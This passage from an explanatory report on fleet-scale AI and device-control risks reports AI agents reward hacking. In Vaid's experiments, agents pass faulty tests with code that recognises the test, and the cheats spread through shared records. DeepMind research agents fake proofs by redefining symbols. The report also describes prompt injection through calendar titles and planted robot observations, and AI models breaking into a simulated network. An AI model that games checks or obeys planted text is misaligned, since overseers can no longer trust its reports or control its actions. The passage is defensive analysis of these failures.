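A language model has no such fixed fields. It receives the maker's rules, the user's request and the retrieved calendar titles as one sequence of tokens, and produces its answer from the whole sequence. Software can label the calendar titles as outside material, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the user than a calendar title, but the software does not enforce this preference, so a cleverly worded title may overcome it.

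A developer also couldn't simply forbid the model from acting on anything in outside material, because people ask assistants to do what an email requests or to follow the recipe on a web page. Whether a sentence is information or an order often depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to infer from the same text.

Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defenses, that someone attacking a robot must get the model to output a valid command that the machine can execute. Many tricks that work on chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. A home assistant largely removes this difficulty because its maker has already built tools that turn an ordinary phrase into a working command.

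Filtering is also harder for devices than for chatbots. A chatbot's maker can block certain content everywhere, but the danger of a physical command depends on the situation. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff. Similarly, a filter can't block every request to open a window, because people ask for that every day.

### When one robot's observations direct another

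In the Gemini attack, the planted text and the devices belonged to the same household. When machines share a controller, text in front of one could also set off another that never came near the text. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in a simulated kitchen in August 2026 (*When Prompts Control Robots*).

The robots, named Alice, Bob and Charlie, usually had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. A central program used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to plan the work, choose each robot's next action and check progress. In the standard design, the program called the model once for all the robots. The prompt listed each robot's observations in a fixed order, and the model returned one action for each robot.

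The researchers planted text either in the task itself or in one robot's observations, as though the robot had read a sign on a wall. In most tests, they tried to make a robot break a mug and an egg. A harder version required four steps, ending with a knife inside the microwave. They did 252 runs of up to 30 steps each, with five runs in most conditions.

#### Results with one robot

In 80 runs with one robot, the attack succeeded and the real task failed in 44. In another ten, the attack succeeded and the robot also finished its task, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would have noticed nothing. The robot finished its task and resisted the attack in six runs. In the remaining 20, both the task and the attack failed.

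In these runs, the model also separated data from instructions to some extent. A blunt order to break things led to 50% of the intended damage when it was part of the task, but only 20% when it was among the observations. The gap shrank to ten percentage points or less when the researchers presented the order as an official override, a safety notice or a formatted command. Complicated attacks were harder to carry out through observations. Those three wordings averaged 63% success with the mug and egg but 15% with the knife and microwave.

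#### Results with several robots

The next table shows what happened to robots whose own observations were clean.

| Robots | Planted text in the observations of | Calls to the model | Runs in which a clean robot joined the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Alice, listed first | Shared | Bob in 5 of 5; 3 of 5 in a repeat |
| Two | Bob, listed second | Shared | Alice in 0 of 5 |
| Three | Alice, listed first | Shared | Bob in 3 of 5, Charlie in 3 of 5 |
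| Three | Charlie, listed last | Shared | None in 5 |
| Two | Alice | Separate for each robot | Bob in 0 of 5 |
| Three | Alice | Separate for each robot | None in 5 |
| Two | Alice, with specially crafted text | Separate for each robot | Bob in 1 of 5 |

With a shared call, Bob often did more damage than Alice. In the first two-robot test, Bob averaged 2.0 attack actions per run, while Alice averaged 0.6 and kept filling the fridge. A monitor that tracked only the robots' movements would have identified the wrong robot as the cause.

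The effect ran only from robots earlier in the prompt to robots later in it. The researchers say this is because the model has already chosen Alice's action before it encounters the text planted in Bob's observations. That can't be quite right, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. They also found that the model tends to assign the damaging action to the second robot even when both have the planted text, which suggests a likelier explanation. If the model gives unusual jobs to robots later in the list, that alone would explain why text planted in Bob's observations doesn't affect Alice's action. The advice to list the least trusted robot last would then need another test.

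Separate calls helped considerably. Five runs without contamination are not much evidence alone, since a robot that misbehaved 40% of the time would still produce five clean runs about 8% of the time. But the three-robot test gave the same result, as did 11 single attempts with more elaborate wording. The twelfth wording, which presented the damage as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying, reached Bob through a memory that all the robots still shared. In one of five runs, Bob broke the egg after finishing its real task.

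Real robots would probably be harder to attack this way. The researchers inserted the text directly, with no camera that might misread a sign, and the system had no safety filters, so they call their rates an upper bound. They also tested only one model, which is old and weak by the standards of late 2026. The mechanism still carries over to other systems. When robots share a call, the model receives everything at once. This lets them coordinate, but it also exposes all of them to whatever any one of them reads. In a distributed robot, the route in the last row of the table can therefore reach beyond one user's devices if the operator puts several users' data into the same call or memory.

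### What a break-in now costs

Most of the other routes require someone to steal a credential or break into a company's network. That used to take scarce expertise, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much of it AI models can now supply. In its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

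AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It follows many recommended defensive practices. AISI's earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, and this one did not. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these figures:

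| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Earlier in the year, AISI had reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through a small, undefended network in six of ten attempts.

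Three conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were working against the models, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. An alert security team might have spotted a 15-hour intrusion and shut it down.

The safeguards on the public versions make a difference. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still gets through, though OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

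No company controls who uses a model that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis which found that these models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, anyone could have a comparable model by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the big jumps of 2026.

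If a network like Zero Energy were all that protected the 200,000 houses in the earlier example, a $168 break-in would cost less than a tenth of a cent per house. That figure leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of getting a first foothold. It also assumes that an attacker can reach the servers that command the devices from the office network, and a vendor can keep the two separate. AISI's test involved no thermostats, chargers or vacuums, so it didn't measure the cost of taking over a fleet after getting into the company.

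## How interacting AI systems fail together

A fleet can also do damage even if nobody breaks into it. Several controllers may each follow their instructions correctly and together produce a result that nobody asked for. This can happen between a vacuum cleaner and a door lock in one apartment, or between rival companies' car chargers across a country.

### Rules that set each other off

Suppose an apartment has three automations. The first starts the robot vacuum every day. The second sets the home to "occupied" when the entrance motion sensor detects movement. The third unlocks the front door in the daytime whenever the home is set to "occupied". While the residents are at work, the vacuum drives past the sensor and the front door unlocks. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) uses this example to explain that such failures are hard to find because each rule is sensible on its own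 and no rule mentions both the vacuum and the door.

Published apps can form chains like this too. Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, analyzed 90 apps from Samsung SmartThings' public repository. CurlingIron turns on electrical outlets when a sensor detects motion. SwitchChangesMode changes the home's mode when a switch changes, and MakeItSo sets switches, locks and thermostats to the positions saved for each mode. In a home with all three apps, motion could unlock a door, depending on the owner's settings.

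Chi and colleagues also describe rules that interfere more directly:

- **Opposite commands.** The researchers wrote two apps that could open and close the same window in the same conditions. When they ran both, the window's switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both in either order.
- **Self-disabling rules.** An air conditioner turns on and pushes the home's electricity use over a limit, so another rule turns it off again.
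- **Loops.** A SmartThings app that turned lights on in the dark and off in bright rooms could make them flash, because the lights themselves made the room bright.

Devices can also form a loop through their effect on the air in a room. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, a heater warms the room until a motorized window opens, and the cold air then turns the heater back on.

Estimates of how common these problems are depend on the method. Wang, Datta and colleagues, in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, built plausible sets of rules from the installation counts of 315,393 automations on IFTTT, a web service that links devices and online accounts, and found at least one potential problem in 66% of the sets. But a potential interaction may never happen, for instance because the heater and the temperature sensor are in different rooms. When Ding, Hu and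 Cheng operated devices in a real three-room home for *IOTSAFE*, only 39 of 130 potential physical interactions occurred. Counts based on rules alone are therefore probably too high for effects that travel through heat, light or movement. They are more reliable for two rules that send opposite commands to one lock, because the layout of the rooms doesn't matter. Ozmen (2024) installed 39 apps, 6 sensors and 14 actuators in a real home and found 16 distinct violations of safety policies.

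The controllers in these studies were ordinary rules, so the conflicts are not evidence that AI models cause them. A model might help find such conflicts if it has the right information. Marghalani and colleagues tested this on a simulated building with 70 apartments and 203 rules, 88 of which conflicted with another rule. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, caught 42 of the 88 with only the text of the rules, and 70 with a map of what each device affects. With the map and seven worked examples, it caught 79 and raised no false alarms.

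A newer model would probably do better with the text alone, but it could only guess that the vacuum passes the sensor. The researchers had an accurate map because they had designed the building. A family would have to make one and update it whenever someone moved a heater.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The vacuum, the sensor and the lock all served the same household. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, separate failures among agents with a common goal from failures among agents that serve different interests. They distinguish:

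- miscoordination, in which agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together;
- conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although another outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none;
- collusion, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

Competent agents can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on driving rules from different countries. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result is not surprising, but two careful suppliers could create the same conflict between their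 robotaxis by accident. Zhan and colleagues observed a less artificial failure in a home system, where the agents' copies of the same task gradually diverged without warning.

The pricing agents of competing power companies could learn to collude and keep prices high. An operator might also use one AI to check another's commands, but this safeguard would fail if the two colluded.

Conflict in this broad sense can arise without hostility, for example among drivers who all want cheap charging and a working power grid.

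### A million chargers and one price

The figures in this example are illustrative. A million electric cars each have a 7-kilowatt (kW) charger. If a tenth of them are charging at any time, they draw 0.7 gigawatts (GW):

100,000 × 7 kW = 0.7 GW

Now suppose electricity becomes cheaper at 11 p.m. and every charger waits for the lower price. At 11 p.m., they all start:

1,000,000 × 7 kW = 7 GW

That is roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and the grid has to supply it at once. An ordinary tariff causes this jump, but someone who had taken over enough appliances could cause a similar one on purpose.

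A shared price and similar software are enough to make the chargers act together, even without a common operator or AI model, so dividing them among twenty rival companies would not prevent it. The chargers would also fail the earlier test for a distributed robot, because they have no shared controller or joint objective. The price partly coordinates them as a controller would, although nobody is using it to give them orders.

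The usual remedy is to start each charger after a random delay, but how much this helps depends on the length of the delay. If each car needs two hours of charging and the delays last up to ten minutes, demand climbs by 0.7 GW a minute instead of jumping, which gives power stations a little time to respond. But by 11:10 every car is charging and demand has still reached 7 GW.

To lower the peak, the starts have to cover a longer period than the charging itself. If they are spread evenly from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., about a third of the cars are charging at once during the busiest hours:

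7 GW × (2 hours / 6 hours) ≈ 2.3 GW

The last cars finish charging at 7 a.m., too late for a driver who leaves at five. That driver can skip the delay and get the car sooner, but everyone shares the cost of the higher peak. If enough drivers do the same, the original problem returns. This fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict, and better software in each charger won't necessarily solve it.

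Financial markets already contain many automated systems that react to one another. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each program's trades changed the conditions that other programs responded to. They add that programs with similar strategies can destabilize a market when they all respond to the same signal. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it, so the crash is better evidence that automation can amplify a disturbance than that it can start one.

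Chargers could enter a loop like that of the heater and the window if the price changed with demand every few minutes. They would start when the price fell, their demand would push it up, and they would stop until it fell again.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike chargers that follow a price, AI agents often read one another's work, which gives bad behavior a way to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied one such behavior, reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments, with preregistered designs and analyses, covered six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. All the tasks were programming problems, and no agent controlled a physical device.

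Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

In teams, the agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labeled by whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

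Both the teammate's example and the team instructions contributed to the cheating. The instructions included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had neither the sentence nor teammates' work to read. In another experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the rate from 44% to 96%. For this model, an ordinary explanation of the check caused much of the cheating, and the example caused most of the rest.

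Models also differed a great deal. One accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% of runs to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

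Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that the code also shows them how to cheat when honest attempts keep failing. The experiments fit both explanations. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still used the method.

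#### Spread through larger groups

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the code of six neighbors, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters reached 30% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Apart from placing the planted agent, Vaid did not choose which agents had a cheating neighbor, so other things that neighbors had in common may explain some of this gap. The experiments with planted files are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

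The cheating did not always continue. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents worked on two problems in the same conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate.

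Outside Vaid's experiments, a shared library had a similar effect in a group of research agents at DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

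A similar failure with devices would require a shared record and a check that agents could pass without doing the job properly. In a hypothetical example, agents run the refrigerators in 500 supermarkets, and the operator judges them by one thermometer in each store. One agent discovers that it can save electricity by cooling only the area around the thermometer, and the operator's software shares that agent's settings with the other stores as a success. Food then spoils even in stores whose agents never looked for a trick. Vaid leaves open whether accepted violations spread outside programming.

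### Who could stop it

Nobody ordered the door to unlock or the million cars to start together. To find out who controls systems like these, it is more useful to ask who could have stopped the outcome, and whether they would have known in time, than to ask the usual question of who gave the order.

In the apartment, the owner can delete a rule, but first has to work out which one caused the problem. A device's effects may also continue after it is turned off. Ding and colleagues describe a baby's room where a rule turns off the heater at 82°F, but the temperature could still rise to 85°F and stay there for about half an hour. The command may also come late, because some home sensors report the temperature only at intervals of ten minutes or more.

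Each company can stop only its own chargers. If twenty companies have 50,000 chargers each, each company sees a modest 0.35 GW and has little reason to worry. The grid operator sees the total but may have no way to stop the chargers except by cutting power to whole districts.

Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to pause trading when prices move too sharply. These work because the trades pass through the exchange. A circuit breaker for chargers would need a similar point from which one party could stop them all. That party would then hold much of the control that dividing the chargers among twenty companies was meant to prevent. It would also have to stop the chargers gradually, since removing 7 GW of demand at once could be as disruptive as adding it.

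When AI agents share their work, the timing of a warning matters most. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate warned against a cheat, 20% of agents used it if it had no label, and 82% used it if it had already passed the tests. Honest agents may also be unable to do more than complain. In a study by Paglieri and colleagues, cited by Vaid, agents reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Agents will not always object, either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which undesired behavior seems to have spread through a swarm, with no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it.

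The operator of the shared record can do more. Vaid recommends that operators let warnings reach the team before accepting the work, and that they accept it only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

It can be as hard to determine who is legally responsible as who is in control. Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and the user may both avoid liability for harm that they did not intend and could not reasonably have expected. Where several parties are responsible, existing rules on joint liability could help to divide the cost. Home automation vendors would have some trouble calling these failures unexpected, because in 2018 Chi and colleagues described how ordinary apps could combine to unlock a door.

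## What happens when one operator's system fails across a fleet

If one company ran all the chargers in the earlier example, it could stagger their starts and avoid the jump at 11 p.m. But a fault in its servers could leave a million cars uncharged. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once because they share a component. That component may be a server, software, a network link or a group of staff.

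### The same average with very different days

Suppose a robotaxi company has 1,000 cars, and each fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. The company loses an average of one car a day:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

A second company's cars never fail on their own, but they all depend on one system, which fails on one day in 1,000 and stops every car for the whole day. The company loses all 1,000 cars on that day and none on the other 999, so it also loses an average of one car a day.

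The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, tells the two apart. It is about 1 for the first company and about 999 for the second:

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 1

(1,000² × 0.001) − 1² = 999

Most real fleets have both kinds of failure. In the table, a third company's cars fail slightly less often than the first company's, and its shared system fails on one day in 10,000.

| Company | Average daily loss | Daily variance | How often ten or more cars fail on one day |
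|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1 car | About 1 | Once in about 25,000 years |
| Nine-tenths independent, one-tenth shared | 1 car | About 101 | Once in about 27 years |
| Shared failures only | 1 car | About 999 | Once in about 2.7 years |

Even if the third company made every car perfectly reliable, its variance would still be about 100, because nearly all of the variance comes from the shared system.

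All three companies would have the same annual reliability figure, but their bad days would be very different. If ten crews can each recover a car in half an hour, the first company's passengers will almost never have to wait for a crew. After a shared failure, the same crews would need 50 hours to clear the roads.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic police officer's figure of at least 100 cars. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page, so the malfunction may have affected only part of the fleet.

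One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when the car stopped. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Another passenger used the car's SOS button, reached a person within seconds and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

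The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", a term that doesn't identify what the cars had in common. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. The messages to passengers fit this explanation. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) presents the loss of contact as established but names no official source.

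Wuhan's transport bureau promised on April 2 to publish the findings of an investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned only "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" to investors in May, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript*. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), a November article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), gives no cause either. The communication failure is therefore still an expert's inference about the cause.

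Apollo Go suspended service across Wuhan the day after the stoppage, and cars did not reappear until August, and then only in a few outlying districts. In November, according to 虎嗅, local officials said that Apollo Go was testing cars on one district's roads before a phased return to commercial service. Cars in other cities also stopped working for a time. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that by late June the service was running normally in Shenzhen, Chongqing and Chengdu but not in Nanjing or Hefei. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months.

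### A queue for remote help in San Francisco

The San Francisco disruption is better documented, partly because Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to explain it to city and state officials. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire led to a power failure across nearly a third of the city, which knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

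Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that the cars managed well at first but overloaded the remote service as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Lightsource, however, reports a complaint about a Waymo stalled at a dark intersection moments after the blackout began.

A backlog like this can form quickly. For example, if ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will stand still for five minutes. It may block other robotaxis, which then need help too.

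The people trying to move the cars also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records that Waymo told city supervisors the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed the hotline. A separately staffed hotline might have stayed available.

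The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. Local News Matters says that over 1,500 became inoperable, but *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the whole fleet at 800 to 1,000. The larger number may be a count of stoppages, since one car could stop several times. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco reported in a filing that driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response in three events, but said its records were incomplete.

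Waymo eventually paused the service, ordered its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It announced at 7 p.m. the next day that it would resume.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. A small remote staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. The blackout caused many cars to need help at once, and the company had too few people to respond.

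### One empty record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents servers and databases to other companies. Its outage of October 20, 2025 began with an error in DNS, the internet's system for looking up a server's address by name. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the address record for one of its main databases in Virginia became empty. Several copies of a program kept such records up to date by applying lists of addresses. Two copies collided:

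1. The first copy was unusually slow and was still applying an old list.
2. The second copy finished applying a newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy replaced the newer list with its old one. It had checked that its list was up to date, but only before it started.
4. The second copy then deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. The record had no addresses left.

AWS ran the program independently in three separate zones so that the work could continue if one failed. This protected against a broken machine, but all three copies had the same flaw and could change the same record. The collision was possible only because more than one copy was running.

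Engineers restored the address information by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. A system that managed AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them. It had so many connections to restore that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. They then had to clear further backlogs elsewhere.

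In people's homes, beds and other products lost functions that didn't need a distant server. If the vendor's app for a heated bed sends each command through the cloud, the user may be unable to change the temperature while the cloud is down, even though the heater works and is in the same room. AWS's account covers only its own services, so it doesn't show how many products failed this way.

This outage is evidence about what happens when devices depend on remote servers. No AI model made the decisions that caused it, and replacing an AI assistant with simple rules would not help if the rules ran on the same servers.

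### What the cloud decides in a robotaxi

Schneier's 2023 essay describes driverless cars as piloted by a central system in the cloud. Waymo's account of the blackout suggests a more complicated division of work:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| How to steer, brake and cross a dark intersection | Software in the car |
| Whether to proceed in some doubtful cases | The car asks, and a remote worker confirms |
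| When the whole fleet should pause, park or return to depots | Waymo |
| How cars should behave in the next blackout | Waymo, through a software update |

So Schneier's description is wrong about ordinary driving. The essay also imagines an AI at the center, but in San Francisco it was people at the center who were overloaded. But the figure of 7,000 signals doesn't measure how independent the cars were, because Waymo doesn't say how many of the crossings needed confirmation.

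Less is public about Apollo Go. If Zhu is right, the cars did not need the servers in Wuhan to steer them, but they would not keep driving without them. Whoever runs the servers can then control a car without piloting it, because even a car that drives itself perfectly can be stopped if it needs a connection to keep going. Anyone else who can cut the connection can stop it too.

This dependence is a design choice. 王 reports that a draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would let operators assist cars remotely but would bar the cars from relying on that help to drive. If the connection failed, the car's own software would have to bring it to a safe stop.

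### When a hundred cars stop safely

A robotaxi that can't continue is supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Baidu has advertised "six-layer minimal risk conditions" for its cars. For a single car, stopping is often sensible, even in a traffic lane, because drivers behind it can usually go around and a recovery crew can reach it.

A hundred cars that stop together can block the routes drivers would use to get around them, and the crews may get stuck in the same traffic. Stopping may be the safest choice for each car even if the combined result is dangerous for an ambulance three streets away. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that Apollo Go's safe-stop mechanism may not have adequately accounted for a large-scale failure. In San Francisco, fire trucks and city buses got stuck behind stalled Waymos (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco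 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Pulling over would avoid much of this, and Zhu considers it the ideal response. But if a car's cameras or driving software have failed, moving to the roadside may be more dangerous than stopping, while a car that has lost only its connection can still sense its surroundings and steer. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, which suggests it had been able to move for at least part of the wait.

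A disconnected car also can't easily detect whether other cars have lost contact too. A broken modem and a failed data center look the same from inside the car, although they call for different behavior. The simplest solution is for every disconnected car to act as though the others had also lost contact, and to get out of traffic before it stops. On an elevated road with no shoulder, the car would have to drive on to an exit without remote monitoring, and a regulator would have to decide that this was less risky than blocking a lane.

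### Repairing every car at once

The same connection that lets one fault reach a whole fleet also lets the operator repair it everywhere. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began sending all its cars an update with more information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. A city that wanted a thousand human taxi drivers to change how they cross dark intersections would have to train each of them, and some would forget the training.

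This safety advantage can outweigh the risk of common-cause failure if the operator learns from many small mistakes before a large one happens. In the earlier example, an update that halved the first company's failure rate would save about 180 car-days a year. AWS used its central control in a similar way when it turned off the faulty address program worldwide until it could fix the fault.

An update can also spread a new fault to every car. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a few cars first and watching them for a week. That works for faults that appear in ordinary driving, but a week with ten cars would not have revealed Waymo's shortage of remote workers, which emerged only with a large fleet and a long blackout. AWS's flaw had also gone unnoticed until one copy of the program ran unusually slowly. To find such faults in advance, an operator has to test the whole system under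 stress, for example by simulating a thousand cars that all request help within the same ten minutes.

Waymo has not shown how its cars would cope with another blackout of that size. Its cars later contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways, and Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

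Waymo can also put fewer cars at risk. It reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm on November 18 and paused the service at around 11 a.m. as streets flooded. Two cars still got stuck in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This approach works only when the operator has some warning, which forecasters can give days before a storm but nobody gave before the substation fire.

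## Solar inverters and household appliances as a test of remote control at scale

A robotaxi company may have a thousand cars in a city, while Europe's solar power depends on millions of inverters, whose makers can probably send commands to most of them. Inverter software follows fixed rules, so this case tests control over a very large number of devices, not AI. Someone who could command enough inverters would be dangerous even without a language model.

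### What an inverter's maker can change

An inverter can convert current without an internet connection. Owners connect it so that an app can show them what their panels produce, and some makers limit the warranty if the inverter isn't connected. The maker uses the connection to diagnose faults and send firmware updates. Companies that combine many rooftop systems into one "virtual power plant" use it to raise or lower the systems' output.

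*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, an April 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, describes who has remote access to solar inverters. A rooftop inverter usually connects to its manufacturer's cloud through the owner's router, and the manufacturer decides what installers and other companies can do there. In a large solar park, the manufacturer normally loses direct access once the plant is running, though it still supplies the firmware. Rooftop systems made up about 65% of Europe's solar capacity in 2024.

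DNV assumes that anyone with remote access can start and stop an inverter, change its output, upload new settings and replace its software. Many brands restrict what outsiders can do, but when DNV assessed real sites, it often found no such restrictions, and default passwords were very common.

An inverter's settings include the limits within which it stays connected to the grid. European standards require it to disconnect if the voltage stays above 110% or below 85% of normal for too long, or if the frequency leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. Someone who narrowed these limits could make inverters disconnect during a minor disturbance, and the owners would notice nothing until then.

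Altered firmware could also be set to act on a certain date or under certain grid conditions. The inverters would need no command at the time of the attack, so disconnecting them from the maker's cloud then wouldn't stop it. DNV found no direct evidence of a deliberate backdoor in the inverters it tested, but it found that makers of industrial devices commonly add a second connection, such as a cellular modem, and don't always document it.

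### DNV's ratings of nine ways in

DNV gives each route of attack three scores from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

risk = impact × ease × likelihood

A loss of 3 to 10 GW has an impact score of 2, or 3 if it is sudden. A loss of more than 10 GW scores 4, or 5 if it is sudden. A total of 25 or more counts as high risk, and 40 or more as critical.

| Route | Impact | Ease | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
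| Flaws in login systems | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36, high |
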